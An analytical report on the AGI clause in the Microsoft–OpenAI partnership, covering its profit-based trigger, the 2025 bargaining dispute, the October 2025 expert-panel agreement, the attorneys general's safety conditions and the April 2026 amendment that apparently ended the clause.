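At the trial in May 2026, Steven Molo, a lawyer for Musk, questioned Nadella about a January 2023 memo from Brad Smith to Microsoft's board. The memo gave a "target redemption amount" of $92 billion on about $13 billion invested. The $92 billion was for Microsoft alone, whereas the $100 billion threshold covered all the early investors. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) calls the amount a goal, but it also capped what Microsoft could redeem.

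According to the January 2026 ruling published by FindLaw, the $92 billion is the sum of the most Microsoft could receive on three investments: $20 billion for the $1 billion it invested in 2019, $12 billion for the $2 billion in 2021, and $60 billion for the $10 billion in 2023. Hood had doubted in 2019 that the cap was much of a constraint, and the next two investments more than quadrupled the maximum Microsoft could receive.

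The target also grew by 20 percent a year from 2025. After four increases it would be 92 × 1.2⁴, or about $191 billion. Molo pointed out in court that the amount would more than double in less than four years. However, the ruling mentions the increase only for the $60 billion from the 2023 investment. If the other $32 billion stays fixed, the target after four increases would be 32 + 60 × 1.2⁴, or about $156 billion.

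| Annual increases | If the whole $92 billion grows | If only the $60 billion grows |
|---|---|---|
| None | $92 billion | $92 billion |
| One | $110 billion | $104 billion |
| Two | $132 billion | $118 billion |
| Three | $159 billion | $136 billion |
| Four | $191 billion | $156 billion |

The ruling may be more precise, because it lists the terms of each investment separately. But the higher figures come from a footnote in Microsoft's own memo, and Nadella confirmed the memo's numbers on the stand. Luciano-Adams also mentions adjustments for inflation, which would raise both columns.

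If the profit test followed these targets, AGI became harder to reach under the contract over time. A system able to earn Microsoft $100 billion would have met the original target but fallen short after one increase. The threshold does seem to have risen, since The Decoder reported in June 2025 that Microsoft's figure was by then above $92 billion.

The total for all investors is less certain. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, said that OpenAI needed to make $275 billion to pay every investor its target. The ruling cites similar testimony from OpenAI's representative, who put the overall profit cap "north of $250 billion". The reported $100 billion may have left out later investors and employees. Even so, it looks low, because Microsoft's $92 billion would leave only $8 billion for the other early investors, some of whom could earn 100 times their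 money. The threshold could therefore have been more than twice as high as reported.

Schizer also pointed out that the annual increases came at the nonprofit's expense. Apart from its own target of about $6 billion, the nonprofit would receive only what was left after the investors had reached theirs. If OpenAI eventually had $350 billion to distribute and targets totaling $275 billion, the nonprofit would get the remaining $75 billion. But if Microsoft's target had grown to $191 billion by then, the targets would total $374 billion and nothing would remain.

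Nadella replied to Molo that the return could also have been "zero" or "negative". This is a reasonable defence of a high return on a risky investment, but a weak reason to use that return to decide when AGI has arrived, since the risk Microsoft took in 2023 is unrelated to what a later system can do.

### How the clause became a bargaining chip

The right to end a contract can give a party leverage even if it never uses that right. By late 2024, OpenAI's executives saw the AGI clause as a path to a better contract, according to a person familiar with the negotiations. OpenAI wanted to replace its capped-profit company, which it could not do without Microsoft's consent, and it hoped to improve other terms. It could press Microsoft to agree by threatening to declare AGI.

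The dispute became public in June 2025. Microsoft wanted OpenAI to remove the clause, and OpenAI had so far refused, according to Arab News' *Microsoft and OpenAI dueling over artificial general intelligence, The Information reports* (2025). The companies said publicly that talks were continuing and that they were optimistic. Microsoft also wanted its rights to OpenAI's technology to last beyond 2030. OpenAI wanted to pay Microsoft a smaller share of its revenue and to sell its models through more cloud providers.

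Altman and Nadella also disagreed about how close AGI was. According to The Decoder, Altman suggested that it was near, while Nadella dismissed such talk as "AGI hype" and said that the real test would be the world economy growing by 10 percent a year. The world economy normally grows by about 3 percent a year, so this test was far stricter than the Charter's definition. Both men may have been sincere, but their views also helped their companies, because Altman's optimism made a declaration of AGI more believable and Nadella's scepticism gave Microsoft grounds to contest one.

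This is a serious problem for a clause that relies on honest judgement. Before the dispute, a statement from OpenAI that AGI was near was mainly a forecast, although it could also help with fundraising. In 2025, such a statement also put pressure on Microsoft. If OpenAI's board had declared AGI that summer, regulators and the public would have struggled to tell whether the board had seen a real advance or wanted better terms. Microsoft would have had a strong incentive to encourage the second interpretation.

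OpenAI also had an unpublished research paper on levels of AI capability that could have affected the talks. A published scale could have given OpenAI's board a ready-made standard for declaring AGI. But if the paper had placed OpenAI's current models low on the scale, Microsoft could have cited it against an early declaration. If the paper treated progress as gradual, with no single point at which AGI arrives, it would also have undermined the idea that a board could announce the date.

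An earlier OpenAI scale had already left open which of its five levels counted as AGI. Fortune (2024) suggested that it might be Level 4, at which AI helps to make inventions, or even a sixth level that OpenAI had not yet described. Fortune also noted that Google DeepMind had published a very different scale the year before. Such vagueness does little harm in a research debate, but in a contract worth billions of dollars it gives a company's lawyers a reason to worry about what its scientists publish. This is bad for safety, because outside researchers and governments need candid assessments of what the leading models can do.

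The companies discussed replacing AGI in the clause with artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. OpenAI would have kept a version of its safeguard, and Microsoft would have kept its rights for longer. But Microsoft's licence would then have covered AGI, which the 2019 clause was meant to prevent. ASI is also no easier to define, so the compromise would mostly have postponed the dispute.

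### What each company stood to lose

OpenAI was under more time pressure. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group leading OpenAI's latest funding round, could withdraw $20 billion if the conversion was not complete by the end of 2025, according to Quartz. Without the conversion, OpenAI would also have had trouble selling shares to the public. OpenAI's leaders discussed campaigning publicly against Microsoft and asking federal regulators to examine the partnership under antitrust law. ITPro's *OpenAI considered accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behavior* describes an offer by OpenAI under which Microsoft would receive a third of the new company and give up its rights to future profits.

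Microsoft could let the talks stall and still keep its share of OpenAI's revenue, its claim on profits and its access to the technology through 2030. Microsoft's Michael Wetter later testified that the company had never rejected a request for approval, according to GeekWire. That is compatible with the reports from 2025, because a long delay can be about as effective as a refusal when the other party has a deadline.

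Microsoft could safely wait only as long as OpenAI did not declare AGI. Microsoft had agreed not to develop its own AGI until 2030, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Decoder. A declaration could therefore have left Microsoft without OpenAI's best system and unable to build a substitute. Microsoft was also struggling to reproduce OpenAI's existing models. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, reportedly complained for weeks that OpenAI was not sharing information it owed under the contract, including how its models reasoned step by step.

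Microsoft had some protection because it also had people inside OpenAI. Through the three investments it had gained the right to place 20 full-time employees there, and Piedmont Exedra reports that the allowance would later rise to one for every ten OpenAI employees. After a declaration of AGI, engineers who had worked on the models would still have known how OpenAI built them. But Suleyman's complaints suggest that this right did not let Microsoft learn everything it wanted to.

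The amount at stake in the revenue share grew for both companies. TechCrunch's *Leaked documents shed light into how much OpenAI pays Microsoft* reported that Microsoft received $493.8 million in 2024 and $865.8 million in the first three quarters of 2025. The monthly average more than doubled, from about $41 million to $96 million. At the reported rate of 20 percent, these payments imply that OpenAI's revenue was at least $2.5 billion in 2024 and $4.3 billion in the first nine months of 2025.

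OpenAI's actual revenue was probably higher, because a source told TechCrunch that the leaked figures were net. Microsoft also pays OpenAI about 20 percent of its revenue from Bing and from selling OpenAI's models on Azure, and it subtracts those payments before recording its receipts.

The revenue share was still a small part of what Microsoft earned from the partnership. Wetter testified that the partnership had brought in about $9.5 billion in direct revenue through March 2025. The Information reported total revenue of more than $30 billion from 2023 to 2025, including server rentals and sales of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Wetter expected Microsoft's total OpenAI-related spending to pass $100 billion by June 2026. OpenAI's request for a lower revenue share was therefore expensive but manageable for Microsoft. Losing access to new models would have been much worse, because products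 such as Copilot depended on them.

OpenAI would probably have gained little by carrying out its threat to declare AGI. A declaration would have started a lawsuit over an untested definition, and Microsoft would have been unlikely to approve the restructuring during the case. SoftBank's deadline could have passed long before a judgment. Axios' *OpenAI's and Microsoft's AI wishlists* (2025) described the two companies at the end of July as still heavily reliant on each other, despite seeking other partners. OpenAI never made the declaration, and in October the companies agreed that independent experts would have to verify any such declaration.

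### Profit as a trigger for a safety term

The best argument for the profit test is that profit can be measured. Accountants can check a company's earnings, but there is no agreed way to check whether a system outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Profit is also harder to fake than a high benchmark score, because a developer can train a model to do well on a test, while profit depends on customers who keep paying for the product. A company that was losing money could not plausibly have claimed to have AGI under this test to escape its contract.

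Profit is also related to what the Charter describes, because employers would pay a lot for a system that could do most paid work better than people. But $100 billion is a low threshold by comparison. The largest technology companies can earn that much in about a year without anything close to AGI, and the contract's figure was a total over many years. If OpenAI kept growing, a very popular chatbot might eventually have passed the test without outperforming people at most work.

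Briggs (2025), in *CIO Talk*, describes a much smaller financial test that Suleyman once proposed, in which an AI would start with $100,000 and try to turn it into $1 million. Luck and market conditions would affect the result, but independent testers could run the experiment many times. Nobody could repeat the 2023 test that way, because it depended on what a system could earn for a whole company's investors.

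The 2023 test also lost much of the advantage of using profit because it was based on what a system could earn, not what it had earned. Accountants can verify past profits, but estimates of future profits depend on assumptions about prices, costs, competitors and how long the system will stay ahead. Those assumptions are nearly as open to dispute as the Charter's definition, and OpenAI needed Microsoft to agree on how to make them. This requirement made it much harder for OpenAI to declare AGI falsely, but it also let Microsoft obstruct a true declaration.

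Requiring profits that OpenAI had already earned would have made the test more objective but much too slow. By the time a system had earned $100 billion, Microsoft could have been selling it for years. Although profits are hard to inflate honestly, a growing company like OpenAI could easily have kept them low by spending more on research and computing, which would have delayed reaching the threshold.

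Profit also depends on factors unrelated to how capable or dangerous a system is. If several developers built equally powerful systems, competition could push prices down until none of them made much money, and OpenAI's system would fail a profit test that it would have passed without competitors. Yet several companies rushing to sell such systems would be more dangerous than one company selling them slowly. If OpenAI withheld a system because it was too dangerous to sell, the system would earn nothing, and Microsoft could argue that it had no commercial value to count.

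Growing targets made the test a worse safety measure, though perhaps by less than it first appears. An increase of 20 percent a year puts the threshold further out of reach only if OpenAI's earning power grows more slowly than that, and its revenue was growing much faster in 2025. But the increase compensated investors for waiting and had no connection to how dangerous a system was.

The test made commercial sense. Investors would keep their exclusive rights until OpenAI had technology that could earn enough to pay them in full, and most of the value after that would go to the nonprofit. The drawback for safety was that a system might have been dangerous for years before it was valuable enough to pay off Microsoft's investment.

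## The October 2025 agreement and its expert panel

Microsoft and OpenAI settled their dispute over the AGI clause in two steps. In September 2025 they signed a non-binding memorandum of understanding and announced it on Microsoft's blog in a three-sentence statement, which included the phrase "our shared commitment to safety" but no terms. They announced the binding agreement on 28 October, the day OpenAI completed its recapitalisation.

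The first item in the October announcement was Microsoft's support for the new public benefit corporation. OpenAI needed that support to restructure. In return, Microsoft gained rights to OpenAI's technology that would continue after AGI. OpenAI kept a weaker version of the AGI clause and gave up its power to decide alone when AGI had arrived.

### What AGI would still have ended

Under the October terms, OpenAI would have stopped sharing new revenue with Microsoft once a panel of experts verified that it had reached AGI. At the reported rate of 20 percent, Microsoft would have received $6 billion in a year when OpenAI took in $30 billion, so even a short delay in verification could have been worth a great deal to Microsoft. The companies added that "payments will be made over a longer period of time", which probably means that OpenAI could defer part of what it owed. If so, it might have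 kept paying after reaching AGI for sales it had made earlier.

Microsoft's exclusive licence and Azure's API exclusivity would also have lasted only until AGI, after which OpenAI could have licensed the same models to Google or Amazon. The companies did not say whether "until AGI" meant until OpenAI declared AGI or until the panel verified the declaration. They probably meant the latter, because the panel would have been much less useful to Microsoft if OpenAI could end the exclusivity just by declaring AGI.

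Microsoft's rights to research IP would have ended when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI defined research IP as the confidential methods used to develop models and systems. The definition excluded a model's architecture, its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and the code for running and fine-tuning it. Microsoft would therefore have lost its rights to the methods for developing new models but kept what it needed to run existing ones and adapt them to new tasks.

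Even that loss would have come late, because Microsoft would already have seen most of the methods behind the AGI system by the time it was verified. OpenAI would also have struggled to prove that Microsoft had relied on an expired right to build a later model.

The companies also counted models "intended for internal deployment or research only" as research IP. This is hard to reconcile with the exclusion of weights, since a model consists mostly of its weights. Most likely, Microsoft could use OpenAI's internal models until AGI and had no right to new ones after that. OpenAI could then have kept a dangerous post-AGI system from Microsoft by not releasing it to anyone. This would have preserved a small part of the 2019 clause, but it would also have harmed safety, because Microsoft would have lost one way of finding out what OpenAI was running internally.

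The joint announcement put a 2030 limit only on research IP, but on an earnings call the next day, recorded in Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*, Microsoft told investors that its revenue share, exclusive rights and Azure's API exclusivity would all continue "until AGI or through 2030". The contract probably contained that date, because investors can sue a company that misleads them, and the companies used the same year for the revenue share in their April 2026 amendment. Microsoft may still have been summarizing loosely, but if the date was in the contract, a finding of AGI after 2030 would have changed almost nothing, because the rights it could end would already have expired.

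| Microsoft's right | If the panel verified AGI before the end of 2030 | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Continued through 2032 and covered post-AGI models | Continued through 2032 |
| Exclusive licence and Azure API exclusivity | Ended | Continued through 2030, by Microsoft's account |
| Research IP | Ended | Continued through 2030 |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Ended, perhaps with deferred payments still due | Continued through 2030, by Microsoft's account |

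### The panel and its unpublished rules

OpenAI described the new procedure in one sentence: once it declared AGI, "that declaration will now be verified by an independent expert panel". The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out that the companies had not named the experts, given their criteria or explained what AGI meant. The companies left out most of what an outsider would need to judge the panel:

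- **Who would appoint it.** In commercial arbitration, each side often picks one member and those two pick a third, who then has the deciding vote. If Microsoft and OpenAI had used that method, the choice of the third expert could have mattered more than the definition of AGI.
- **Who could serve.** Many people who understand frontier AI have worked for one of the large developers, own shares in one or rely on one for research funding. A strict rule on conflicts of interest would have excluded much of the available expertise.
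- **What test it would apply.** AI scientists could assess whether a system outperforms people at most paid work. If the 2023 profit threshold was still in the contract, the panel would have needed people who could forecast a company's earnings.
- **What evidence it would see.** OpenAI held the model and the test results. A panel that could not run its own tests would have depended on the company whose declaration it was checking.
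- **How long it could take.** Microsoft would have kept its exclusivity and its revenue share during the review, so it would have gained from a slow one.
- **Whether anyone could appeal.** The companies did not say whether a court could overturn the panel's decision, or whether OpenAI could make a second declaration after a rejection.

It is also unclear who at OpenAI would have made the declaration. Under the old structure, the nonprofit board was responsible for this. In October the companies wrote only that AGI would be "declared by OpenAI", which could mean the Foundation's board, the new corporation's board or its executives. Nearly the same people sat on both boards, but the choice between them would still have made some difference. The corporation's directors may weigh shareholders' interests on questions other than safety, and whether AGI has arrived is not obviously a safety question.

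Neither company appears to have published any of these details since. On 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and partners, the two companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). This confirms that the contract contained a definition, but it does not show whether the companies had kept the 2019 wording, the profit threshold or both, or had agreed on something new in October.

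The February statement was mostly about money. Amazon was one of OpenAI's new partners, and Microsoft wanted to make clear that the partnership did not weaken its own rights. Azure remained the only cloud for "stateless" APIs, which keep no memory of earlier requests. If OpenAI and Amazon built a product that made such requests to OpenAI's models, Azure would still host those requests. Microsoft would also receive a share of what OpenAI earned from partnerships with other cloud providers. Both the exclusivity and the revenue share were due to end at AGI, so each new OpenAI partnership gave Microsoft more to lose from a verdict that AGI had been reached.

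Meanwhile, both chief executives were playing down the term on which these rights depended. The Decoder reported that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025. He and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, later said they aimed to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would "define what that means" then. In a joint podcast, Altman and Nadella made clear that they did not share a definition of AGI or a timeline for reaching it. This disagreement mattered only if the contract was vague, in which case the panel would have had to decide what the two signatories had meant, and either could have challenged its answer.

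Choosing a test would have been hard even with a clear definition. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the testers' standard software and 99.9 percent with software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. In this test, a model has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out its goals without written instructions. A panel that used a single benchmark like this could have reached either verdict, depending on which software it chose.

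### Whether the panel was an improvement

The best argument for the panel is that OpenAI should not have been able to decide alone whether it had reached AGI, since it had a stake in the answer and the only known check on a false declaration was a lawsuit. As TechRadar put it, OpenAI could no longer declare AGI unilaterally. Companies similarly let an independent accounting firm settle price disputes after a takeover. Experts are usually quicker than a court and understand the subject better.

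The panel also made the threat of declaring AGI less useful in negotiations. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI could worry Microsoft by hinting that AGI was near. After October, it would have had to convince independent experts as well, so a bluff was less likely to work. The public might also have trusted a declaration more if people outside OpenAI had confirmed it.

But the panel could review only a declaration that OpenAI chose to make. It therefore guarded against a false declaration but not against a late one or none at all, which was more dangerous to the public. The companies mentioned no way for the experts to begin a review themselves, or for Microsoft, a regulator or an employee to ask for one.

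The agreement also made it less likely that a real AGI would receive the label promptly, because the panel had to confirm OpenAI's declaration. For example, if OpenAI had a 50 percent chance of declaring AGI within a year of reaching it, and the panel had an 80 percent chance of confirming a true declaration, the chance of both would be 40 percent. A more cautious panel would have lowered that chance further, and experts asked to confirm that AGI had arrived might well have been cautious.

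The October terms also gave OpenAI less to gain from declaring AGI, because a declaration could no longer keep its best commercial model from Microsoft. OpenAI still stood to save billions of dollars in revenue share, which gave it a stronger reason to declare AGI than the old nonprofit board had. The new terms probably made a declaration more likely to be about money and less likely to be about control of the technology.

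The panel would have judged a system's capability, not its safety. As far as the companies revealed, the panel could not have delayed a release, required further tests or refused to verify AGI on the grounds that the system was dangerous. Astra illustrates the difference. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), it was the first model that OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that it might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing without deciding whether Astra was AGI, and a panel verdict on that question would not have established whether the model was safe to release.

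OpenAI made no public declaration of AGI in the six months before the companies amended the agreement, so the panel had nothing to verify. It is unclear whether anyone appointed its members. Brockman, by then OpenAI's president, told reporters at Astra's launch that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. When asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

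Under the October terms, that remark would have been more awkward. A personal opinion would probably not have counted as a declaration, but Microsoft, investors and reporters would all have asked why OpenAI was not submitting its claim to the experts. The panel might therefore have discouraged careless claims about AGI. Siegler complained of the launch that AGI had become a marketing term, and it is easier to use the term that way when nobody has to prove the claim. But executives who sincerely thought that AGI had arrived would also have had a legal reason to keep quiet.

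### Microsoft's rights after AGI and the safety guardrails

The October agreement reversed the central term of the 2019 contract, which had excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence. The licence to models and products "now includes models post-AGI, with appropriate safety guardrails", and it ran through 2032, two years longer than before. If OpenAI had reached AGI at the end of 2029, Microsoft could have used it in its own products for three years.

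This removed most of what the 2019 clause withheld from Microsoft. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and lawyers who had campaigned against the original restructuring plan, calls the end of nonprofit governance of AGI "a poignant loss". OpenAI had once promised to reserve AGI technologies for the nonprofit to govern. Because Microsoft's rights did not cover AGI, OpenAI could also have decided not to commercialise it if that was better for humanity. According to the statement, this is no longer the case.

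That is a slight overstatement, because no published term obliged OpenAI to sell AGI, and by Altman's account of the licence, OpenAI could still have withheld a system from everyone. But it could no longer have offered AGI to the public while withholding it from Microsoft. Releasing AGI slowly under its own supervision would also have become much harder, because Microsoft would have been entitled to sell the same system.

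The published list of terms mentioned safety only in the phrase "appropriate safety guardrails", which the companies did not explain. The guardrails could have been filters on a model's answers, limits on who could use it, protection of its weights against theft or a requirement for joint testing. The companies also did not say who would decide what was appropriate. If OpenAI decided, it might have been able to use the phrase to withhold a post-AGI model until Microsoft met its demands. If Microsoft decided, the phrase would have added little to the safety rules Microsoft already applied to its own products.

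The legal form of the guardrails would also have mattered. If they were a condition of the licence, Microsoft would have had no right to use a post-AGI model without them, and OpenAI could have asked a court to stop Microsoft from doing so. If they were only a separate promise, the licence would probably have survived a breach, and OpenAI would have had the same trouble proving damages as Microsoft would over a skipped joint review.

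The published wording applied the guardrails only to post-AGI models, so, like the 2019 clause, they did not cover dangerous models that fell short of AGI. If "post-AGI" depended on a declaration, as seems likely, OpenAI could have sold systems well past the Charter's definition of AGI without the guardrails taking effect. The companies could have avoided this by tying the guardrails to specific dangerous abilities, as AI developers already did in their own safety policies.

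A defender of the agreement could say that guardrails are a better safety measure than excluding one company. Microsoft might also have distributed AGI more carefully than some of the other companies OpenAI might have sold it to. These are reasonable arguments for replacing the old clause with precise safety terms, but weak ones for using a phrase that nobody outside the two companies could interpret or check.

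### Microsoft's own AGI and the compute thresholds

Microsoft had reportedly agreed not to develop its own AGI until 2030, but the October agreement let it pursue AGI immediately, alone or with other companies. This change made Microsoft less dependent on OpenAI, which was sensible for its shareholders after the events of November 2023. The change also added a very rich competitor, with rights to much of OpenAI's technology, to the race that OpenAI had warned about in its Charter.

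Under the agreement, if Microsoft used OpenAI's IP to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared it, Microsoft's models would be "subject to compute thresholds", presumably upper limits on the computing power used to train them. The companies said the thresholds were significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time, but gave no number or unit.

The unit matters because a limit on the size of a computer is looser than a limit on total computation. Training a model on 100,000 chips for six months uses about twice as much computation as training on the same chips for three months. Under a limit on size, Microsoft could have done more computation without breaking the rules by training for longer.

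Thresholds far above existing practice would not have restrained Microsoft at first, but they might have later, as training runs grew. Less than a year after the agreement, OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 graphics processors, the chips on which developers train most AI models, and called the run its largest so far. It is not known whether that was near the limit for Microsoft.

The thresholds look more like protection for OpenAI's business than for the public. They applied only to Microsoft, and only when it used OpenAI's IP. Microsoft could have trained a model of any size with its own methods, and OpenAI accepted no limit on itself. The thresholds would also have lapsed at AGI, when a limit on the scale of training might have been most useful for safety.

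The wording gave OpenAI another reason to hesitate before declaring AGI. The thresholds applied "prior to AGI being declared", and the summary did not mention verification. On a literal reading, a declaration would have freed Microsoft from the thresholds even if the panel then rejected it. The contract may well have been more precise than the summary, but OpenAI's lawyers would have had to consider this possibility before any announcement.

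Another new term let OpenAI release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if the models met "requisite capability criteria". If these criteria set a ceiling on capability, they would be a safety measure, because a developer cannot recall a model once people have copied it. But Microsoft had a commercial motive for a ceiling too, since it was paying for exclusive rights to models that OpenAI might otherwise give away. The companies did not publish the criteria or say who would apply them.

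The remaining changes were commercial. Microsoft lost its right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing contracts and any claim to OpenAI's consumer hardware. OpenAI could develop products with other companies and run the non-API products on any cloud. It could also offer API access to American national security agencies on any cloud. These terms made OpenAI more independent of Microsoft well before AGI, so it had less need for the AGI clause as a way out.

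### The attorneys general's safety conditions

While the companies were weakening the AGI clause, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained separate safety commitments from OpenAI in return for not opposing OpenAI's restructuring. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

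The most important condition preserves the power of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee to hold back a model's release even if the model has passed OpenAI's own risk thresholds. This power applies to any model, whether or not anyone considers it AGI, so it covers the dangerous pre-AGI systems that both the 2019 clause and the expert panel left out.

The conditions are also easier to enforce than the panel's unpublished rules, and the attorney general, unlike Microsoft, makes no money when OpenAI releases a model. In its memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI agreed that a San Francisco court would settle disputes and that neither party could end the memorandum without the other's written consent. The new corporation must give the committee a contractual right to approve its safety decisions, and its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's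 office every quarter. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or a change to the corporation's mission.

OpenAI also agreed that the new corporation would publish the Charter as the principles it uses to carry out its mission. The Charter includes the promise to stop competing with a safer rival and assist it, so the commitment to publish it still matters even though OpenAI left the promise out of its new principles in April 2026. Not For Private Gain welcomed the commitment but warned that the promise would legally bind the corporation only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which does not include it.

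Critics doubted that the Foundation would use its powers. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the Foundation's control was "illusory" because the nonprofit had never visibly imposed its values on the company. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that OpenAI did not respond to questions about how it would keep the Foundation independent. An unpublished document from September 2024 sets out the committee's full powers. The committee's members are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees.

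The Foundation also has a financial reason to favour speed. It will receive extra shares if OpenAI's stock rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Its 26 percent stake was worth about $130 billion at closing, which values the company at about $500 billion and puts the target at roughly $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain warns that this incentive could bias the committee's release decisions.

Microsoft gained some influence over the new corporation's directors as well. The Foundation alone appoints them, but shareholders can also remove them by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any 12 months. At closing, Microsoft held 27 percent and the remaining shareholders other than the Foundation held 47 percent, for a combined 74 percent. If votes followed those stakes, these shareholders could have removed a director whom the Foundation supported, but only if Microsoft agreed, and the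 Foundation would still have chosen the replacement.

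## The April 2026 amendment and the end of the AGI clause

Microsoft and OpenAI amended their contract again on 27 April 2026, six months after they announced the expert panel. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) counts this as at least the third revision since the start of 2025. The amendment removed nearly everything that a finding of AGI could still have changed, and most reporters concluded that the AGI clause was dead.

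### The announced terms

Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, so OpenAI can license the same technology to Microsoft's competitors. OpenAI can also sell all its products through any cloud provider, though they will still ship first on Azure "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Read literally, the exception applies only when Microsoft is both unable and unwilling to support them, but Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, takes it to apply when Microsoft is either one.

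Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its own revenue through 2030, up to a total cap. These payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

OpenAI did not mention AGI or the expert panel in the announcement. Reporters inferred that the clause had ended because OpenAI said the payments would continue regardless of its technical progress, which would include reaching AGI. Under the October 2025 terms, the payments would have stopped once the panel verified AGI.

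Writers differed in how confidently they drew this conclusion. Willison wrote "as far as I can tell", and Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) called the phrase "an apparent reference" to the clause. Field (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*, reported that the companies had officially dropped the clause and that there was no longer a panel, but quoted no confirmation from either company.

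The inference is sound for the revenue share, and Microsoft's exclusive rights ended in April whether or not OpenAI reaches AGI. For the rest of the contract, the best evidence is Brockman's remark at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger. As OpenAI's president, he should know, but he was answering a reporter's question and may not have been thinking about every term.

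Field added that OpenAI may now never have to announce that it has reached AGI, but it was probably never obliged to.

### What may still be in force

Companies usually amend a contract by replacing particular sections and leaving the rest as it was. If Microsoft and OpenAI did that, any October term they did not mention in April could still apply. They may instead have removed every reference to AGI, as Brockman's remark suggests, but the public terms don't show which they did.

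Whether the panel still has a role depends on Microsoft's rights to research IP, the confidential methods behind OpenAI's models. Under the October 2025 agreement, a declaration of AGI verified by the panel would have ended those rights, along with Microsoft's exclusivity and revenue share. Exclusivity and revenue share no longer depend on AGI. If the companies kept the AGI trigger for research IP, the panel's verdict could still end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's newest methods before the end of 2030. If they removed it, the panel has nothing left to decide. Removal is more likely, because it would be strange to keep a panel of experts for one right that expires in 2030 anyway.

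It is also unclear whether Microsoft still has rights to research IP. The April summary mentions only "models and products". Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report for the year to June 2026, describes rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, "including models and infrastructure", for use in Microsoft's products. This wording doesn't mention research methods, but "including" means the list is not complete.

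The most important unresolved question is whether the safety guardrails still apply. In October, Microsoft's licence covered post-AGI models "with appropriate safety guardrails". The companies did not repeat that phrase in April. If they deleted it, Microsoft can use OpenAI's most powerful future models under the same terms as any other model. If they kept it but abolished the procedure for deciding when AGI has arrived, then unless the contract contains another test, which neither company has described, nobody can say which models count as post-AGI, and Microsoft could argue that none does.

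In October 2025, Microsoft accepted limits on its own AGI work in the form of compute thresholds on models it developed with OpenAI's IP before OpenAI declared AGI. If the thresholds survive and OpenAI never declares AGI, they could bind Microsoft for as long as the agreement lasts. Microsoft would have been careless to accept that, so the companies probably removed the thresholds or gave them an end date.

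In its annual report, Microsoft states that the companies extended their partnership in October 2025 and April 2026, and that Microsoft will continue to receive revenue-sharing payments. The report's overview of the partnership does not mention AGI or a panel. Microsoft would have had good reason to warn shareholders there if an AGI declaration by OpenAI could still end an important right, so the omission is mild evidence that the trigger has been removed.

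OpenAI's own filing for a share sale would be more useful because it might show whether the guardrails exist and what they require, but the draft that CBS News reported in June 2026 is still confidential. American rules require a company to publish such a filing at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares to investors. However, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reported in September that Altman had ruled out a listing in 2026, citing the work still needed on safety and alignment.

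*Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026), published on 28 July, is almost certainly a late retelling of the April announcement, although Malik wrote that the companies had "revised their partnership again". Every contract term in the article matches that announcement: the non-exclusive licence through 2032, the freedom to use other clouds, the capped payments through 2030 and the end of Microsoft's payments to OpenAI. Neither company appears to have announced any further change to the AGI terms by early December 2026.

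The safety conditions that OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general in October 2025 are separate from the Microsoft contract, so the April amendment could not remove them. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can still hold back a model, whatever the terms of Microsoft's licence.

### Why both companies were willing to drop it

OpenAI gave up little in the April amendment, because Microsoft immediately granted it most of what a declaration of AGI would have brought. The amendment ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, as a declaration would have, and capped the revenue share, which a declaration would have stopped. OpenAI did not have to prove to a panel that it had reached AGI or risk a lawsuit over what the term means.

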